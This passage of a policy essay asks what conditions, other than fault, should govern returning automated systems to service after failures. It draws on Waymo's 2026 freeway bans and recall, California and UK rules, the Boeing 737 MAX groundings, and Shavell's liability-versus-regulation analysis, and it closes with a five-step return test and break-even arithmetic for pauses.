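Anthropic's release pause sets a condition for a model's first release, but a company could apply the same condition to a model's return after an accident. If someone used a model to attack a hospital's computers, a developer relying on the fault test could return the model to service immediately because the attacker was to blame. Under Anthropic's condition, the model would stay off the market until its filters could stop the next attacker.

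The weakness is that Anthropic sets the standard and decides when it has met it. The company has given outside evaluators, including METR and SecureBio, access to its models similar to what employees have, which should make it harder to lower the standard quietly. Mowshowitz, who often criticizes the AI companies, considers even Anthropic's best practices "woefully inadequate". The pause may also be less of a sacrifice than it sounds. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after Amodei's essay, although one morning's trading is little evidence of what a long pause would cost.

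## What conditions other than fault can govern a return to service?

Waymo stopped carrying passengers on freeways twice in 2026 because its cars had driven into construction zones. The incidents behind the second stop caused no injuries or collisions, so there was no accident to assign blame for. California made the return depend on whether Waymo had fixed the problem. But Waymo had already released one fix, after which its cars drove into a construction zone again.

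### Waymo's freeway service

The dates up to the end of June come from the recall report that Waymo filed, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026):

- April 11 and 19: In six incidents in Phoenix, Waymo cars drive past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has improved how it learns of closures and responds to them.
- May 18: Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area enter lanes under construction by driving between the cones. Waymo restricts freeway driving again the next day.
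- June 8: Waymo's safety board decides on a recall, which covers 3,871 vehicles.
- June 16 to 29: Waymo installs new software. It begins to resume freeway operations on June 25.
- Late July: Freeway rides start to return, according to Holt (2026), in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*.
- November 5: Three cars enter an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame.
- November 6: A Waymo on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tries to get past Highway Patrol cars running a traffic break, in which officers deliberately slow the traffic behind them.
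- November 11: California's DMV bars driverless Waymos from the state's freeways. Waymo stops freeway rides in its other markets too.

The June 25 date may refer to driving without the public aboard, which would explain why the press put the return a month later.

The DMV said that Waymo's driverless freeway operations posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because its cars kept entering zones where people were working, according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that the department cited the restrictions and corrective actions that followed the May incidents. Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

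*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the order covers Waymo's driverless testing and passenger service. Waymo can still test on freeways with a trained specialist behind the wheel. The restriction will last until Waymo shows that it has taken "effective corrective actions". Potter reports that the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, and that it has given no timeline. The freeway pause was still in force on November 20, according to Anderson's *Waymo Has Just Stopped All Freeway Operations In The U.S* (2026), and there was no public report of its end by early December.

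### Why the fix was hard to check

In April the cars missed signs at ramps, and Waymo responded partly by getting better information about closures. In May the cars came in from the next lane, so better handling of ramps might not have stopped them. The June software went further by improving how the cars recognize construction zones, giving those zones more weight against other hazards, and slowing the car when it might be in one. It also improved the response to emergency vehicles, but only when the car detected that it might be in a construction zone, so this change might not have helped with a traffic break on an open freeway.

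Waymo hasn't said publicly why three cars still entered the closure in November. The cars may have met a new variant of the problem, or the June software may have worked less well than Waymo's tests suggested.

The fix may still have helped. There were 13 known incursions in the five or six weeks before Waymo's May restriction, and the DMV has named only three cars in the 14 weeks after freeway rides returned. But nobody outside Waymo knows how many closures the cars passed correctly in either period. The three cars also entered the same closure and run much the same software, so their entries look more like one failure than three.

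Some invented numbers show how much evidence a fix like this needs. Suppose the old software entered one in every 500 closures it met. If the chance of failure at each closure is p, the chance of getting through n closures without a failure is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 1/500, the old software would get through 500 closures without a failure 37% of the time, so the new software doing the same would be weak evidence that it was better. It would take about 1,500 closures to reduce that chance to 5%, and about 15,000 to show with the same confidence that the new software fails less than once in 5,000 closures.

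A company can't easily collect that many real closures in a few weeks, so it has to rely on simulations and staged closures, which include only the situations that somebody thought of.

Waymo's cars had a similar problem with school buses. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), cars that had stopped for a school bus could set off again while its lights were still flashing. Waymo had updated the software on every affected car by the time it filed that report in December 2025. The next month, Waymo cars illegally passed a stopped school bus, and the NTSB is investigating, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalling 3,900 Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Closed Construction Zones* (2026). It isn't clear yet whether the cause was the same.

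### What California's rules require

California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced in April that the department could now impose targeted restrictions, such as limits on fleet size, location, speed or weather conditions. The DMV used this power to close the freeways to Waymo without stopping its street service.

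California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* allows the DMV to suspend a permit with 30 days' notice if, for example, the company lets its insurance lapse, submits misleading information, or runs cars that pose "an unreasonable risk of accident, death, injury, or exacerbating injury". The phrase "exacerbating injury" fits what Cruise's car did to a woman another driver had already hit.

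The DMV can act immediately on several grounds, including:

- The company has misrepresented safety information.
- The cars are subject to an open federal recall of their automated driving system.
- The cars' performance poses an imminent hazard.

None of these grounds depends on whether there was a crash or who caused it. The company has five days to request a hearing, which the DMV must hold within 21 days of the request, but the order stays in force in the meantime.

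To end a restriction, the company submits data describing how it has addressed the deficiencies. The DMV must lift the restriction once it is satisfied. The rules don't set a minimum amount of testing for this, even for a company trying to regain access to freeways, although the DMV could ask for one. By contrast, a company adding freeways to its permit for the first time must test for at least 25,000 miles and submit an updated safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe).

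Even 25,000 miles without a failure would show only that failures probably happen less than once every 8,300 miles, by the same arithmetic as before.

### Recalls

Federal recall law also doesn't depend on fault. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect must report it to NHTSA and fix it for free. In *United States v. General Motors* (1975), a federal appeals court considered truck wheels that broke when owners overloaded their trucks. It held that a part can be defective, and so subject to recall, even if the owner's misuse contributed to the failure, as long as the manufacturer could reasonably have expected the misuse.

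A recall doesn't require NHTSA to test or approve a remedy before cars go back on the road, though the agency can later challenge one that doesn't work. When Waymo announced the freeway recall, NHTSA sent a letter, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), acknowledging the notice and asking Waymo to check the details. In its report at that stage, according to NHTSA's published copy, Waymo described the remedy in one sentence and promised an update. Waymo had already begun to resume freeway operations by the time it filed the fuller description on July 2.

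A recall can also begin with a temporary fix. After a Waymo drove onto a flooded road in April, the company tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while it worked on a permanent remedy, according to NHTSA. This order is sensible because restricting where cars can drive is usually much faster than repairing and testing their software.

### Britain's inspectors

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 counts a vehicle as self-driving only if it can travel "safely and legally", and it defines the two requirements separately. "Safely" means to an acceptably safe standard, and "legally" means with an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic rules. A car that never broke a rule could therefore still fail the safety requirement.

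Under this law, the government can change, suspend or withdraw a vehicle's authorization, or order the company to correct a problem or pay a fine. Withholding safety information or giving false information can be a crime. If Cruise had been operating under this law, it might have been prosecuted as well as suspended for what it left out of its reports.

The Act also provides for inspectors to investigate incidents involving automated vehicles. They can enter premises, seize evidence and require people to answer questions. Their purpose is to understand and reduce risks, and the Act says their role is not to establish blame or liability. The government planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027, so no fleet has yet returned to service under it.

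People may speak more openly to an investigator who isn't trying to decide whom to punish. But these investigations can be slow. The NTSB took 20 months to finish its report on Elaine Herzberg's death, and no company would willingly keep a fleet parked that long. Investigators can publish early findings, though, and in aviation they usually issue a preliminary report within about a month. Aviation also offers a clear example of what can happen when an aircraft keeps flying after an early report.

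### The Boeing 737 MAX

On October 29, 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had triggered MCAS, flight-control software new to the 737 MAX. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilots lost control. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

The same plane had suffered the same fault on its previous flight. That crew switched off the motor that MCAS used to move part of the tail, and landed safely. After Indonesian investigators published their preliminary report in November, Boeing issued a public statement that focused on the airline's repairs. Boeing also pointed out that the investigators hadn't said in the report whether the pilots of Flight 610 had used the procedure that saved the earlier flight.

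Both points had some merit. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee, in its final report of October 2019, found that a repair shop had miscalibrated the sensor, that the airline's mechanics hadn't detected this when they installed it, and that the crew had managed the emergency poorly. But the committee listed nine contributing factors, which also included MCAS's reliance on a single sensor and Boeing's wrong assumptions about how pilots would react. It listed them in chronological order and didn't rank them by importance.

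Meanwhile, airlines kept flying the plane. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, ordered airlines to remind pilots how to switch off the motor, and Boeing began to change the software. In December 2018 the FAA estimated that, without a software fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its life, assuming that 99 out of 100 crews responded correctly. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure later criticized the agency for letting the plane keep flying despite that estimate.

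On March 10, 2019, 132 days after the first crash, MCAS pushed down the nose of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302. The pilots switched off the motor, as the procedure required. But the plane was flying so fast that they couldn't turn the backup wheel by hand. They switched the motor back on, MCAS activated again, and all 157 people on board died.

The reminder to pilots was an interim fix that relied on them to do something difficult in conditions where nobody had properly tested whether they could.

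The FAA grounded the plane three days later, after most other countries had, and kept it grounded for 20 months. It required these changes, among others:

- MCAS compares two sensors and doesn't activate if they disagree.
- It activates only once each time the sensors detect a problem, and never more strongly than the pilots can counter by pulling back on the controls.
- Pilots train for an MCAS failure in a simulator.
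- Airlines test the sensors on every plane and make a flight without passengers before putting it back into service.

The review also found dangers that neither crash had revealed. In June 2019, FAA pilots in a simulator discovered that a flight computer fault could also push the nose down, and Boeing had to redesign how the plane's two computers check each other.

Regulators could decide whether MCAS was safe without settling how much of the second crash was the pilots' fault. In December 2022, when American airlines had been flying the repaired plane for two years, the NTSB complained that Ethiopia's final report had paid too little attention to how the pilots handled the emergency.

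### Why permission and liability do different jobs

If companies have to pay for crashes, it may seem unnecessary for a regulator to approve their return. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, compares the two approaches on four points:

| Question | Which approach it tends to favor |
|---|---|
| Who knows more about the risk? | Liability, if the company does |
| Could the company pay for all the harm? | Regulation, if it couldn't |
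| Would the people it harms sue successfully? | Regulation, if they often wouldn't |
| What does it cost to run? | Liability, because courts get involved only after harm |

Some considerations favor relying on lawsuits to govern a return to service, and others favor regulation. Waymo knows far more about its software than the DMV does, and it could pay damages for a construction worker's death, although a startup might not be able to pay for several. But nobody can sue over a car that drove through a work zone and hit no one. The threat of a future lawsuit still gives the company a reason to be careful, but the courts won't examine the software until somebody gets hurt, while the DMV could act on the near miss.

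Shavell concludes that the best policy will often use both liability and regulation. In a related model he published the same year, the regulator can then set a lower minimum safety standard than it would without liability.

Suppose two companies want to return their systems to service after similar failures. The right amount of testing is one week for company A and six weeks for company B, but the regulator can't tell which company needs which. If liability were the only incentive to test, A wouldn't test at all because it has little money, while B has plenty to lose and would test for five weeks.

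If the regulator relies only on its own rule, it might require three weeks of testing from both, which is too long for A and much too short for B. If liability also applies, the regulator can require one week. A then tests for one week and B for five, so both come close to the right amount.

The example works because the company with the more dangerous flaw is also the one that can pay for a disaster. If B were poor, it would stop testing after one week. A regulator should therefore require a company that couldn't pay for a disaster to test more or buy insurance.

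Shavell also argues that obeying a regulation shouldn't automatically protect a company from being sued, since regulators miss things. Conversely, resolving a company's liability shouldn't automatically allow it to resume service. Even after a company has paid for a crash or shown that it owes nothing, the regulator doesn't know whether the car will do the same thing again.

### A return test in five steps

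The cases point to a return condition with five steps:

1. Find the cause. The company should explain the system's behavior well enough to predict when it would happen again. Waymo's recall report attributed the May incidents to the software giving too much weight to other hazards "and/or" not recognizing the construction zone. Those are different problems, and the report doesn't say how often each occurred. (Its box for the cause of the defect is blank.)
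2. Have someone independent review whether the system could have avoided the harm. The reviewers need the full logs, and they should consider how the car approached the danger as well as how fast it reacted. They should do this even if another person was clearly at fault.
3. Test the fix on the original failure and on variants of it. For a construction zone, testers could change the spacing of the cones, the lighting, and the lane or ramp that the car comes from. They should keep some variants secret from the engineers, so that the software can't be tuned to pass. They should also check for new problems, such as stopping on an open freeway because of a stray cone.
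4. Return with limits. The company could start on a few roads, at low speeds, or with a specialist behind the wheel, as Uber did in Pittsburgh. It would lift each limit after a set number of miles or encounters.
5. Say in advance what would stop the cars again. The trigger should include near misses, because Waymo's incursions would never have shown up in a count of crashes.

A well-chosen trigger will seldom stop a good fix. Suppose the old software entered two closures a week, and the company says the new version has cut that by 90%. Over four weeks, the old version would have entered eight closures on average, and the new one should enter 0.8 if the company is right. If the rule is to stop at the third incursion, and incursions happen independently, the chance of stopping software that is as good as claimed is about 5%. The chance of failing to stop software that is no better than the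 old version is about 1%.

A rule like that still allows two incursions into places where people may be working. During the trial, it would be safer to have someone in the driver's seat who can brake, and to count each time they have to brake. Incursions should also be counted by closure, not by car, since one badly placed row of cones could lead several cars into the same closure in a night. After the first car goes in, the company should send the others another way.

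Fault is still relevant to the decision. A finding that the automated car broke a rule gives reviewers an obvious place to start and should make a quick return harder. A finding that somebody else broke a rule can rule out some explanations and show that part of the remedy lies elsewhere. For example, if a truck driver reversed into a shuttle, the delivery company may need to train its drivers. Fault also matters for deciding who pays.

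The steps don't have to take long. If a drunk driver hits a robotaxi that has been waiting at a red light for 20 seconds, the logs will show within an hour that the robotaxi had no good way to avoid the crash. With nothing to fix, the fleet can keep running or return the same day. The fault test and the five steps give the same answer in this case, but they differ when the logs show that the car braked late or did something odd.

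### How many lives does a pause cost?

If robotaxis crash less than people do, every week they spend parked puts some passengers back in more dangerous cars. A pause reduces harm only if:

r + f > s × h

- r is the robotaxis' usual rate of injury crashes, without the flaw.
- f is the extra harm from the flaw, measured in average injury crashes.
- s is the number of miles that people drive for each robotaxi mile lost.
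- h is the human rate of injury crashes.

Waymo's estimate of an 82% reduction in injury crashes corresponds to about 0.7 such crashes per million miles for Waymo and about 3.8 for human drivers.

The share s matters a great deal. Many of Waymo's miles are empty, and nobody needs to replace most of those. Some people would take a train or stay at home, though others would call a taxi that also drives around empty. The table shows how much harm a flaw has to do before a pause is worthwhile:

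| Human miles per robotaxi mile lost | Break-even harm from the flaw, per million miles |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 3.1 |
| 0.75 | 2.2 |
| 0.50 | 1.2 |
| 0.25 | 0.3 |

Suppose the flaw kills people, and each death counts as much as 50 average injury crashes. The break-even point is then one death every 41 million miles if people drive half of the lost miles, or one every 16 million if they drive all of them. A flaw that kills more often than that justifies parking the whole fleet.

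These figures count Waymo's crashes as equally serious as human drivers' crashes, which understates Waymo's reported advantage, since that advantage is larger for serious injuries. They also come mostly from city streets. A freeway ban sends some riders to Waymo's own street service and others to human drivers on freeways, where crashes are less frequent but happen at higher speeds. So the table can't show whether California's order will save lives.

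The objection to pauses is serious, because a regulator who suspended a fleet for months over a flaw that did little harm could easily cause more injuries than the flaw.

The best answer to the objection is to pause less of the service. Suppose the flaw adds 0.5 injury crashes per million miles across the fleet, but all of them happen in 5% of those miles, such as on freeways at night. People drive half of any lost miles. The options compare like this:

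| Decision | Extra injury crashes per million miles of normal service |
|---|---|
| Keep everything running | 0.5 |
| Park the whole fleet | 1.2 |
| Stop only the affected 5% | 0.06 |

Suspending only the driving that the flaw affects is by far the best choice here, and grounding the whole fleet is the worst. A partial suspension only works if someone understands the flaw well enough to know where it matters, which is another reason to start by finding the cause.

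Just after a crash, nobody may know whether the system has a flaw. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a serious one that would add 20 injury crashes per million miles. The expected harm is then 2 additional injury crashes per million miles, which is above the break-even point of 1.2, so it makes sense to stop the fleet while engineers read the logs. If they find no flaw, the expected harm drops to zero and every further day of waiting does more harm than good. With a 5% chance of a flaw, the expected harm would be 1, and the fleet should keep driving while they investigate.

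The objection is stronger if a one-month pause delays the whole growth of robotaxis by a month, because the public then loses a month of safer driving at the size the service would eventually have reached. On the same assumptions, that would mean about 1,200 more injury crashes for a future service of a billion miles a month. But a limited pause probably causes a much smaller delay, since Waymo is still running its street service and testing on freeways with specialists. A bad crash after a hasty return could also cause a much longer delay than a careful pause. Uber's and Cruise's worst crashes kept their cars off the road for months.

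The regulator controls some of the delay. California DMV's rules set a deadline for holding a hearing, but none for deciding whether a company's fix is good enough. If the DMV had to answer within, say, 30 days of receiving the data, and explain what was missing if it refused, Waymo would have less reason to rush a fix, and its passengers would spend less time waiting for a finished fix to be approved.
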